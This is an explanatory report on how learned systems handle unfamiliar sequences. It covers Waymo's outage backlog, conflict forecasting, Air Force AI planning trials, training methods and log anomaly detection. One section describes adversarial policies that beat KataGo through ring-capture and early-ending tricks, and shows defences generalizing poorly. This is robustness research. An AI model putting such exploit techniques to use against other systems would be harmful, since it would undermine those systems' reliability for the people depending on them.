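The system had encountered dark traffic lights before. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement published a few days later, Waymo explained that its cars treat them as four-way stops and had crossed more than 7,000 that day. But a car sometimes sent a remote employee a request to confirm that its plan was safe. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it operated on a smaller scale, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some waited too long for an answer.

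Each car faced a familiar situation and responded in a familiar way. The number of cars in that situation at the same time was new, and a scenario library made of separate junctions would not contain it. Waiting for confirmation is sensible for one car, but it can block a street when dozens do it.

Waymo announced that it would give all its cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and that it would revise its confirmation checks and emergency procedures. This is the company's own account, and we can't calculate a success rate from the 7,000 crossings without knowing how many cars got stuck. The changes address the cause Waymo identified, much as RAD's new rules addressed the known failures of PDM-Closed. They would help in another power cut, but might not in a different event that makes many cars request assistance at once.

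## What happens when an opponent or a crisis does something without precedent?

The power cut that held up Waymo's taxis was an accident, but an opponent in a game or a war can choose a sequence of actions because the system will handle it badly. Past frequencies then no longer show what is likely to happen next.

Suppose a system fails in one situation out of 10,000. If situations arrive by chance, a user who meets 1,000 of them has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one failure. An opponent who knows how to create the bad situation can make the system fail every time until someone fixes it. The Good-Turing estimate of how often something new will turn up doesn't help here, because it assumes new observations come from the same source as the old ones.

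Game theorists measure a player's exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent can win from that player than from a perfect one. A player can have an excellent average record and still be highly exploitable.

### A weak player that beats the strongest program

Go is a good test case because its rules never change and the best programs are far stronger than any human. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

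KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. In July 2026 it lost a series 2–1 to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, but Shin had a two-stone handicap in his favour, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Before the series, he said that winning an even game against AI was "currently impossible", according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026).

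KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search explores how the game might continue. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but couldn't inspect its internal workings. It started with random moves against early, weak versions of KataGo and faced stronger ones as it improved.

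The adversary learned to get KataGo to end the game too early, and won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo played without search. A single hand-written rule stopped this completely. Wang and colleagues then trained an adversary against the corrected program, and it found an unrelated weakness. This adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

This adversary won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at that setting. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it used ten million steps per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

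The adversary doesn't play Go well and loses to human amateurs. Its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. In a typical game that KataGo lost to it, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone handicap, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. The weakness is therefore a general misjudgment that a person can understand and exploit without copying an exact sequence of moves.

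### Why self-play missed it

Each of the adversary's moves is legal and ordinary, but together they form a prefix that KataGo had probably almost never seen in training. The games are also out-of-distribution in the strict sense, because they involve a kind of player absent from training. When KataGo plays itself, both sides avoid moves that KataGo rates as bad, so the positions that follow such moves are as rare as they were in the expert Othello games.

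Tseng, McLean and colleagues also consider self-play the most likely cause in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They suggest that playing only against an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. Results from much smaller games fit this explanation. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) added navigation tasks to two simple card games, so that players rarely reached the important decisions by chance. Ordinary self-play produced more exploitable players than training that started some games from more varied positions, and the gap grew as the tasks got longer.

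### Each defence stopped the previous attack

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games to a May 2023 version using only 32 search steps. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new versions, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 steps.

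Tseng and colleagues then tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's neural network with a transformer, in case the original type of network caused the weakness. The table shows how well adversaries did against the programs they were trained to beat.

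| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version, against a different kind of attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more positions added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
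| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences generalized poorly, and this was clearest in the nine-round version. It beat every adversary from the earlier rounds, but the last adversary still won 42% of games against it. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary that the program had not faced in the nine rounds. This adversary won 81% of games at 512 steps, with less than 5% of the computation used for the defended program.

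All the adversaries from the nine rounds captured a ring. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but Tseng and colleagues report that these differences are subtle to humans and don't make the attack much harder to stop. A novice can learn the defence from a short explanation, whereas the program had thousands of examples and still learned each variant more or less separately.

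More search did help, cutting the fresh adversary's wins to 4% of games at 4,096 steps. Training the adversaries also took 18 times as much computation over the nine rounds as training the defences. Both groups of researchers leave open the possibility that a Go program trained against enough different attacks might eventually take too much computation to beat this way. The newest version tested dates from May 2024, so the results don't show whether the version that Shin played still has the weakness.

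An opponent may not need to practise for months against an exact copy of the system it wants to beat, which few real opponents could do. The original ring adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs, without training against either. These rates are low, but an ordinary player who loses to amateurs would win practically none of these games.

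### AI planning aids in the US Air Force

In 2025 the US Air Force held a series of trials called DASH to test whether AI tools could speed up military planning. In DASH-2, the tools had to propose courses of action (possible plans) that specified which aircraft and weapons to use against given targets.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the AI tools produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. That is about 400 times as many per minute. But Major General Robert Claude, who gave these figures, said the tools' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and described the errors as subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

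In the more favourable official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley describes the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. Both statements could be true, because human plans can be faulty too, but Henley gives no error rate for the staff. She reports that a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

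If many plans are faulty, generating them quickly makes the errors harder to catch. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of the 300 plans for each problem would be wrong, and staff would have to find subtle errors in plans that arrived faster than anyone could read them.

DASH-3 had a wider range of problems, from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's options were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the options from humans, who took about 19 minutes. Henley gives no figures for the other tools.

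According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, the Air Force itself evaluated the plans. It was judging its own project, which is normal for an early trial but provides weaker evidence than an independent rating. Neither account identifies the evaluators or their criteria, or makes clear whether the evaluators knew which plans came from a machine.

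The human participants also scored their 48% under difficult conditions. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, told Breaking Defense that the problems were designed to take participants outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most had experience of air operations only, and one had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual data. A staff working on familiar problems might well have scored higher.

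The scenario and its data were new to the tools as well. But people and tools both received about 20 pages of briefing material in advance, including the commander's aims and the probability that each missile or jammer would defeat a given target. The company with the best tool had converted all of this into a form its software could use. Ohlund attributes the tools' advantage to the fact that people forgot or misremembered details under pressure and computers did not. This is good evidence that a tool can quickly apply many unfamiliar facts once it has them.

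An enemy who does something without precedent changes the facts in the briefing. A plan that depends on a jammer working 80% of the time may be viable according to the briefing but fail against an enemy who has found a way around the jammer. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense describes an enemy who adapted to the plans or used tactics missing from the briefing. The 97% and 48% figures therefore don't measure how well the tools or the staff would cope with an enemy who did something new.

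The simulation couldn't fully model even the weather, so human organizers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The tools may have had fewer chances to repeat the kind of error that Claude had described after DASH-2. Ohlund considered none of the six companies' tools ready for operational use. Generating options is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's scheme.

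### Forecasting the start of a conflict

Armed groups often try to surprise their enemies, but outbreaks of violence would be hard to forecast even if nobody hid anything, because most of the record covers places where violence is under way or has just stopped.

Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, studied monthly data from about 190 countries. They counted an onset whenever deaths from armed conflict began or resumed after a pause. The monthly risk that a conflict will resume is close to 40% just after it stops, about 0.5% after two years of peace, and about 0.2% after ten years. Almost 90% of the 2,112 onsets came within two years of earlier violence, so a model could learn how a longer peace ends from little more than 200 cases.

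A low risk also makes warnings unreliable, even if the model is equally good at spotting trouble everywhere. Suppose it gives a warning before half of all onsets and a false alarm in 5% of the other months. Over 1,000 months at each level of risk, we would expect the following:

| | Just after a conflict | After ten years of peace |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly risk | 40% | 0.2% |
| Onsets | 400 | 2 |
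| Correct warnings | 200 | 1 |
| False alarms | 30 | 50 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 87% | 2% |

An average over all countries would mostly reflect the left-hand column. A rule that predicts violence wherever there was violence recently would score well on that average, but it would never predict an onset in a long-peaceful country. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, by Blattman, Dube and colleagues, used unusually detailed data on Colombia and Indonesia, and its models reliably identified places with persistent violence. Mueller and Rauh quote its conclusion that the models predicted new outbreaks and escalations poorly.

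To find evidence that doesn't depend on past violence, Mueller and Rauh used more than four million newspaper articles. One program calculated each topic's share of coverage in each country and month. Another combined these shares with the country's conflict history in a large set of decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions. The first questions were mostly about past violence, and the news mattered more where there had been none. Some of the useful topics weren't about fighting. Trade and business, for example, were associated with lower risk. Mueller and Rauh report that the method gave useful forecasts even for countries with more than ten years of peace.

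More recent papers still describe the onset of conflict as hard to predict. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) argues that models which extrapolate past patterns can't predict when new conflicts will begin or when existing ones will end. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) concludes that current systems are much better at identifying places at risk than at predicting when violence will break out there.

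The system in *The geometry of conflict* (2026) forecasts deaths only in zones that had some in the previous 12 months. It can predict violence in a small, previously quiet area within such a zone, but not outside these zones. The zones still include most future deaths, because most violence continues where it has already occurred.

*The geometry of conflict* also explains why the usual scoring discourages warnings. Suppose each of the two onsets in the right-hand column of the table causes ten deaths, and each warning forecasts ten deaths. If the score is the sum of squared errors, a model that always forecasts zero has an error of 200. The model that gives the 51 warnings has an error of 5,100, because it misses one onset and raises 50 false alarms. Training to reduce this error would teach a model never to predict an onset. The paper suggests scoring active zones by their error and giving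 a separate, large reward for correctly predicting onsets elsewhere.

Warnings that are nearly always wrong can still be worth acting on. In Mueller and Rauh's analysis, the decision depends on the costs of intervention and of conflict, and on how often intervention works. If intervention prevents one conflict in four and costs a thousandth as much as a conflict, responding to all 51 warnings would cost about 5% as much as a conflict and prevent a quarter of a conflict on average. If intervention cost ten times as much, responding to them all would cost about twice as much as it saved.

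Acting on a forecast also makes the forecast harder to judge. If a government responds to a correct warning and peace holds, the warning will look like a false alarm in the record. GESDA's *Predicting the onset of armed conflict* adds that published predictions can influence events by changing public opinion or by revealing the point at which outside intervention becomes likely. An armed group that knows this point could keep its violence just below it.

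## Which methods improve performance on unseen sequences, and at what cost?

As the insurance log showed, two rules can fit every recorded sequence and still predict different outcomes for a new one. To improve performance in such cases, a method has to add information that the recorded sequences don't provide. Shared item tokens draw on product descriptions, plan checkers use exact rules, and hybrid driving planners rely on their designers' knowledge. Four broader approaches are to create new training sequences, train a model to recombine known parts, look for relations that hold in every environment, and let the model adapt during use.

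### Creating new orders with a grammar

Recordings contain only some of the orders in which people can do a task. In 50Salads, a set of videos of people making salads, the tomato comes before the cucumber in 67% of the videos, although either order works. A model trained on these videos learns the cooks' habits along with the real requirements of the recipe. Qiu and Rajan (2025), in *Action Sequence Augmentation for Action Anticipation*, add alternatives to the training data in six steps:

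1. Sort the actions by object. "Pour cereal into bowl" counts as one action on the cereal and another on the bowl.
2. For each pair of actions on the same object, calculate how often one precedes the other in recordings that contain both. If A comes first in more than a set share of them, B depends on A. Otherwise the two are independent.
3. Write a grammar for each recording, which is a set of rules for arranging its actions. Dependent actions keep their order, and independent ones can swap.
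4. Run a parser on the start of the recording. This program keeps track of the position in the grammar and lists every action that could come next.
5. Combine the recorded prefix with each alternative next action to make new training examples.
6. Make further copies with some actions in the prefix deleted or replaced, to imitate mistakes in recognizing actions from video.

Suppose someone takes a bowl, pours in cereal, pours in milk and stirs. Both pouring actions depend on taking the bowl, and stirring depends on both, but the cereal and milk are independent. The grammar has two rules:

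- breakfast → take bowl, filling, stir
- filling → (cereal, milk) or (milk, cereal)

In the recording, the cereal comes after "take bowl", and the parser adds the milk as an alternative next step. If the person is also making coffee, the parser can include taking a cup as an option before the cereal is finished.

The same procedure would find the missing order in the insurance log. No check comes before another in more than three of the five cases, so with a 90% threshold the grammar would treat all three checks as independent and allow all six orders. From the first case, the parser would produce a new example in which C3 follows A, B, C1. But no recorded case begins A, B, C1, C3, so step 5 would not produce an example of what comes next. The method mainly adds new continuations of recorded prefixes, not complete new sequences.

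Qiu and Rajan tested the method on 50Salads and two sets of kitchen videos filmed from the cook's viewpoint. The score is the share of cases in which the right action was among the model's top five predictions, averaged over the kinds of action. The method raised this score by 0.7 to 2.8 percentage points in nine combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain was for a transformer called RAFTformer on the EGTEA Gaze+ videos. The table compares ways of adding examples on that dataset.

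| Examples added to the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Random changes to prefixes and next actions | 62.2% |
| Next actions predicted by another model | 63.6% |
| Each of the next five recorded actions, as if it came next | 64.8% |
| Next actions allowed by the grammar | 65.3% |
| The same, plus random changes to the prefixes | 66.3% |

The grammar contributes only a small part of the improvement. Treating each of the next five recorded actions as a possible next action raises the score by 1.3 points, and using the grammar to choose alternatives adds another 0.5. The two methods are similar because the grammar contains only actions from the same video, so its alternatives are also actions the cook took later. The baseline is uncertain because Qiu and Rajan report it as 62.1% in other comparisons on the same videos.

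None of these scores is for unseen orders alone, so the higher scores could come partly from better predictions on familiar prefixes. The method also reduced the average imbalance between the two orders of independent actions from 0.28 to 0.10 on EGTEA Gaze+, but it would do so even if the model learned nothing, because it adds the rarer orders to the data.

The method's main drawback is that it adds twelve training examples for every original one, but it may reduce the number of recordings needed. With three videos per task and the added examples, RAFTformer scored 64.7%, more than it did with about ten videos per task and no added examples. Qiu and Rajan don't report its score with three videos and no added examples, so we can't tell how much the added examples raised the score.

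The method fails when the grammar is wrong. If two independent actions occur together in three recordings, there is a 25% chance that they come in the same order every time, and the grammar will include that coincidence as a rule. Rules about pairs of actions can also miss a real constraint. In one of Qiu and Rajan's examples, someone opens a drawer, takes out a knife and then a pot, and closes the drawer. Their list of dependencies requires the drawer to be opened before the pot comes out, but doesn't require the pot to come out before the drawer closes. They also acknowledge that the method assumes no action serves two goals at once.

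### Creating dangerous traffic

In driving, the new sequences have to include good responses as well as dangerous events. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with an existing traffic scene and chooses one vehicle as the attacker. The method changes the attacker's path as little as needed to create a specified danger, such as cutting in too closely. It then calculates a safe response for the other car. This response can begin only after the attack becomes visible, and a planner learns by imitating it.

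They used these scenes to retrain Diffusion Planner, one of the learned planners that did badly in the work zones. The next table shows how often the retrained planner caused a collision or left the road in two sets of dangerous test scenes. One set came from their own generator, and the other from an older method that combines all the aims in a weighted sum. The last column shows the change in the distance the planner covered in the original, harmless scenes, as a percentage of the recorded driver's distance.

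| Scenes added to the planner's original data | Failures, own test scenes | Failures, older method's test scenes | Change in distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 55.3% | – |
| Original scenes without an attack | 40.5% | 57.7% | +1.3 points |
| Attacks with the default response | 34.0% | 53.4% | −1.1 points |
| Attacks, response keeps a 1.5-second gap | 26.7% | 46.5% | −3.7 points |
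| The same, with harder braking by the attacker | 24.2% | 43.1% | −4.2 points |
| Older method, response keeps a 1.5-second gap | 21.7% | 42.5% | −4.5 points |

The response that the planner had to imitate affected the failure rate more than the attacks did. Adding attacks with the default response lowered the failure rate by 2.8 points, though this figure may be too high because the researchers selected test scenes partly for being difficult for the planner in the first row. Requiring a gap of 1.5 seconds, with almost the same attacks, lowered it by another 7.3 points, but the planner drove more slowly in scenes where nothing dangerous happened. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the required gap determines this trade-off between failures and speed, whichever generator is used.

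A generator can therefore pass its makers' assumptions on to the planner. In this case, they chose the gap and the kinds of danger, and the training and test scenes contained only cut-ins and braking vehicles on highways. The lower failure rates don't show that the planner would handle a different danger better. Generating a wider range of dangers is difficult. A US government classification lists 37 kinds of situation that precede crashes. The public data could represent 16 of them, and the generator produced at least one valid scene for 11 of those.

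People also can't think of every rare situation. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called SemanticPlan, for which annotators listed about 80 unusual situations from their own driving experience. The researchers then dropped those the simulator couldn't easily show, such as snow-covered roads, potholes and small debris. A training set made this way would lack those situations too, along with any the annotators had never encountered or thought of. One alternative is to vary recorded drives without designing a particular danger. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that a system called SimScale improved planners by adding 147,000 simulated scenes in which the car has to recover from a deviation.

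### Changing what the words mean

A network can also learn to recombine parts if training makes it useless to memorize what each part means. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, call their version of this meta-learning for compositionality. It divides training into 100,000 short episodes, each with its own small artificial language:

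1. A program invents a language with four words for colours and three words for operations, such as repeating a colour or reversing an order.
2. The network receives 14 instructions with their answers, together with a new instruction that has no answer. If "dax" means red and "fep" means "three times", the answer to "dax fep" is red, red, red.
3. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the right answer to the new instruction more likely.
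4. The next episode has different meanings. "Dax" may now be blue, or an operation.

Only the ability to work out meanings from the examples and combine them helps in every episode. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the network has to learn any new language from the examples given with the question.

Lake and Baroni also applied the idea to SCAN, a test of translating commands into actions. They swapped the meanings of words of the same type between episodes, so "jump" might mean walking in one episode and looking in another.

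| Test | Errors, ordinary training | Errors, changing meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Random commands | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| New combinations with "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| New combinations with "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| Longer action sequences | – | 100% |

Swapping the words greatly improves performance on "jump" and barely reduces accuracy on ordinary commands. But it also gives the network information that was missing from the original test, that "jump" behaves like the other verbs, and it works because someone already knew which words were interchangeable.

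In an office log, one could swap the three checks between episodes in the same way. Swapping a check with the decision D would teach the network that the office can decide before it finishes checking. So the designer must know the parts and their roles, but not every combination of them.

The method fails when the new task has a different structure from the training episodes. It got every longer SCAN sequence wrong, and every sentence with a new structure in another language test. Lake and Baroni acknowledge this limit and expect the method to work when a new episode resembles the training episodes as a whole, even if the question contains a new combination.

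Later findings differ on how close that resemblance must be. Lake and Baroni report that their most systematic network could infer some rules absent from every training episode. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) found that the method performed poorly on rules only slightly outside the training range. For instance, an operation in training could produce at most eight coloured discs, so "repeat five times" could occur but "repeat nine times" could not, though a person who understood the first would presumably understand the second.

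They also found inconsistent answers on many problems inside the training range, which is more damaging because the method's developers say it should work there. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) likewise gives several examples in which the trained network fails to combine parts reliably. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) extends the method beyond language to abstract spatial puzzles. For planning, the failure on longer sequences is the most serious limitation, since a new plan is often longer than the recorded ones.

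### Looking for relations that don't change

Invariant learning is meant for cases where the source of the data changes, for example when a model trained in two offices is used in a third. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) explains that relations that reflect how events are produced should hold in every environment, whereas accidental correlations often change. Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all the data and uses both.

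The best-known method is invariant risk minimization. As *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes it, the method needs training data labeled by environment, such as a city or a year. It looks for features of the input for which the same predictor is optimal in every environment. If several sets of features qualify, it chooses the one with the lowest error on all the data together.

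Suppose an insurer wants to predict which claims will go to an inspector, using only one feature. The size of the claim predicts this correctly 80% of the time in both training offices. Whether the claim arrived by phone or by post predicts it correctly 95% of the time in the first office and 85% in the second. With equal numbers of claims from each office, ordinary training will select the arrival method, because it is right 90% of the time on average. Invariant learning will select size instead, because the arrival method's relation to inspections differs between the offices.

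In a third office where the way of arrival is right only 40% of the time, predicting from size instead doubles the accuracy, provided that size works as well there as in the first two offices. But it lowers accuracy in those two by ten percentage points, even if the insurer never opens a third. If the way of arrival had been right 90% of the time in both offices, the method would have had no basis for rejecting it.

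The method therefore needs environments that differ in the right respects. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) describes such methods as having a "voracious appetite for environments" and notes that with only one environment they are equivalent to ordinary training. A related method, causal intervention, averages the prediction over the possible values of a misleading factor, but it requires a way to identify that factor.

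In practice, ordinary training is often hard to beat. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* cites earlier work in which invariant risk minimization generalized poorly in theory and in experiments, and adds that the mathematical problem is hard to solve in practice. Ordinary training can also be improved by combining data from several environments, which helped one planner in the work-zone tests, or by choosing better settings, such as the regularization that helped in the artificial office with five parallel steps. Neither experiment included an invariant method, so they show only how well ordinary training should be expected to do in a fair comparison.

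Finding a stable relation also doesn't help when the relation that matters has changed. In the dated log, where D replaced C after the process changed, the best prediction from the prefix differs between the two years, so invariant learning with the years as environments would discard the prefix. The right approach for a new case is to predict from the prefix using the relation from the more recent year.

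### Adapting during use

A system can respond to a change like that if it learns from new cases as they arrive. The simplest way is to discard old cases. Suppose C followed A and B in 1,000 cases before the process changed, and D has followed them ever since. A lookup table that counts all cases will predict C until more than 1,000 new ones have arrived, while a table that counts only the last 20 will switch to D after 11.

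Forgetting makes predictions less reliable when nothing has changed. If C follows 60% of the time and D 40%, D will still outnumber C in about 13% of runs of 20 cases, and the short table will then predict the less likely step. A longer memory would reduce these errors but respond to real changes more slowly.

Models that learn from examples in the prompt can adapt without changing their weights. Lake and Baroni's network does this with 14 examples. When they drew answers at random according to the network's probabilities, 82.4% were right, compared with 80.7% for 25 people who had studied the same examples. On answers longer than any in the examples, the network got 77.8% right and people got 72.5%. The training data included human kinds of error at about the rate people make them, so the close match with people is less impressive than it looks. The network could still learn unfamiliar meanings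 from a few examples because training had prepared it for very similar tasks.

Retrieval methods search a store of past cases for useful examples. *VilPact*, the test based on household videos, includes a retrieval system with a knowledge base of 2,402 action sequences and each action's preconditions and effects. Given the person's stated goal and the actions at the start of the video, the system retrieves the most similar sequences and uses them to choose among six possible continuations. The probabilities from the neural networks in the study did not reliably indicate which continuation was plausible, and comparing the options with several relevant sequences worked better. But all the systems, with or without retrieval, relied heavily on the written goal and made little use of the video. That would be a problem if a person pursued a familiar goal in an unusual way, because the evidence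 of that would be in the video.

A third option is to update the model's weights for each new task. Model-agnostic meta-learning, introduced in 2017, chooses starting weights from which a little further training works well. Goodale and Mascarenhas report that it generalized better outside the training range than Lake and Baroni's method, which keeps the weights fixed. But it needs a new round of training for every task, and enough correct answers to train on.

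GPT-6 Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness that preserved its reasoning between turns. This suggests how much a planner can gain from experience during a task, at least in games whose rules stay fixed.

All these forms of adaptation fail when the first response has to be right. A driving planner, for example, can't avoid a collision by learning from feedback that comes only after the crash. Feedback can also be too rare, as with new conflicts in countries that have long been at peace, or become outdated when an opponent changes tactics.

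### What each method must know in advance

The four approaches were tested on different tasks and with different measures, so we can't rank them by their reported gains. Comparing what each one needs before it can help is more useful.

| Approach | What it needs in advance | When it fails | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training sequences | Rules for realistic sequences and, for planners, good responses | The rules are wrong or leave something out | More training data, and sometimes overcautious behaviour |
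| Training for recombination | The parts, and which of them are interchangeable | The new task is longer or has a different structure | Many specially designed training episodes |
| Invariant learning | Labelled data from several suitably different environments | The important relation itself changes | Lower accuracy in familiar environments |
| Adaptation during use | Early feedback, or examples of similar cases | The first response must be right, or feedback soon becomes outdated | Less reliable predictions when nothing has changed, or extra computation |

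A grammar is the most direct of the four methods for handling the insurance office's missing order of checks, because the existing log already suggests that the checks are independent. Invariant learning would add little if all the claims come from one office. Adaptation is the best choice after the process changes, since earlier cases can't show what the new process is.

If an office already knows that its checks can happen in any order, it may not need any of these methods, because a lookup table keyed by the set of completed steps would be enough.

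## Can a system tell that a sequence is unfamiliar?

No training method prevents every error on new sequences, so it would help if a system could detect when it is likely to make one. It could then decline to answer, ask a person or take a cautious action. The usual warning signals are a low probability for the top prediction, disagreement among separately trained models, a low likelihood for the whole sequence, and a long distance to the nearest recorded case.

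### What the warning signals measure

The probability of the model's top answer is the easiest signal to obtain, because the model already computes it. It was useful in the shopping data, where SASRec's confidence rose with the share of repeated transitions, but it doesn't show how much data supports the answer.

Suppose a model predicts whether an insurer will pay or refuse a claim, using only the number of reminders sent to the customer. With no reminders, the score for refusal is 3 below the score for payment, and each reminder raises it by 2. Softmax then gives refusal a probability of 5% after no reminders, 27% after one, 73% after two and 95% after three. If no claim in the training data had more than three reminders, a claim with eight is unfamiliar, yet the model gives refusal a probability of 99.9998%, higher than for any claim it learned from. That prediction could easily be wrong,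 for instance if claims with that many reminders usually end in a settlement. In a real example of such confidence, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% shortly before it lost.

Developers can check a model's probabilities on held-out cases. A model is calibrated if, for example, nine in ten of the predictions it gives a 90% probability are right. Calibration is also an average. If one case in ten is unfamiliar, a model that gives every prediction 90% is perfectly calibrated overall when it is right on 95% of familiar cases and only 45% of unfamiliar ones.

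To measure disagreement, developers train several models from different random starting weights or on different parts of the data. If an insurance claim repeats a check, models that learned that the decision comes sixth will disagree with models that learned that it follows the completed checks. This shows that the training data doesn't settle the answer. But models with the same design and similar data can also share a mistake. Copies of the reminder model would probably all agree because they would extend the same trend to eight reminders.

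The likelihood of a sequence shrinks with every step, so 20 steps with a probability of 50% each have a likelihood of about one in a million even if nothing unusual has happened. Comparing sequences of different lengths fairly requires taking an average per step or looking separately at the least likely step.

Distance to the nearest recorded case depends on what one compares. The next table applies four simple checks to the five-case insurance log.

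| New case | New as a whole? | New action? | New transition? | New counts of actions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C1, C3, C2, D, E (the missing order) | Yes | No | No | No |
| A, B, D, C1, C2, C3, E (decision before the checks) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A, B, C1, C2, C3, C1, D, E (one check repeated) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A, F, B, C1, C2, C3, D, E (unknown activity) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

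Only the first check flags all four cases, and it also flags the missing order, which is probably harmless. None of the checks would detect a change in the process that makes a familiar prefix continue differently.

### When software treats novelty as a fault

Researchers can use computer logs to test how well such signals work in practice, because monitoring software treats novelty as evidence of a fault and public datasets record which cases were faults. Most of the research uses two datasets, HDFS and BGL. HDFS comes from a distributed file system and contains 575,061 sessions, 2.9% of which are faulty. Each session is the history of one block of data. BGL comes from a Blue Gene/L supercomputer.

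DeepLog, a detector from 2017, trains an LSTM on normal logs to predict the next event and reports a fault when the actual event doesn't fit the prediction. Le and Zhang (2022) point out in *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* that DeepLog therefore marks every new type of event as a fault.

A merely uncommon event can have the same effect. In an example from *Recomposition vs. Prediction* (2020), a program opens file A, reads it twice and then opens file B. This is normal, but a detector of this kind may report it because another read of file A is more common at that point. *AnomalyGen* (2026) describes the same problem for valid sequences that are missing from sparse training data.

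### Simple checks and deep learning

Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2024), in *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets*, analysed six public datasets and concluded that most faults don't appear mainly as changes in the order of events, and that simple techniques can detect most of them. Their code collection, *anomaly detection log datasets*, includes results for several checks on HDFS. Each check was trained on about 1% of the normal sessions and tested on separating 16,838 faulty sessions from 552,640 normal ones. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are real faults) with recall (the share of faults found), and a perfect score is 1.

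| What the check looks for | Faults found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New types of event | 36% | 95 | 0.53 |
| Many edits needed to match a known sequence | 58% | 543 | 0.72 |
| New transitions | 80% | 1,311 | 0.85 |
| Unusual counts of events | 99% | 1,373 | 0.96 |

The best check ignores order and counts how often each event occurs. This works because the three most common normal sequences in HDFS, for example, differ only in when one event occurs among the first four. Like the order of the insurance checks, this difference is harmless, and it doesn't change the counts. More than half of all normal sessions have exactly the same counts.

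For comparison, DeepLog scored 0.91 on HDFS in Le and Zhang's tests, but it trained on a much larger share of the data. The simple checks may also have had an advantage, because each needs a threshold. According to the code page *count vector clustering*, the threshold for another version of HDFS was the one that gave the best detection performance, which an operator can't know in advance.

A simple check for new types of event does even better on BGL. It found 99.95% of the faulty log lines, with false alarms on 0.1% of the normal ones. However, it was trained on a random sample of normal lines from the whole recording period, whereas an operator would have only past messages to train on.

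Le and Zhang measured how much this matters. They divided BGL into hours and trained DeepLog on 80% of the data. Its F1 was 0.93 when the training hours were chosen at random, but 0.43 when it trained on the earlier hours and was tested on the later ones. In the later hours, it still found 99% of those with faults, but it raised an alarm in about 625 of the 981 test hours, and about 456 of those 625 were normal. LogRobust, which also learned from labelled faults and used the words in each message, had an F1 of 0.97 on the same later hours. Either difference could explain its higher score.

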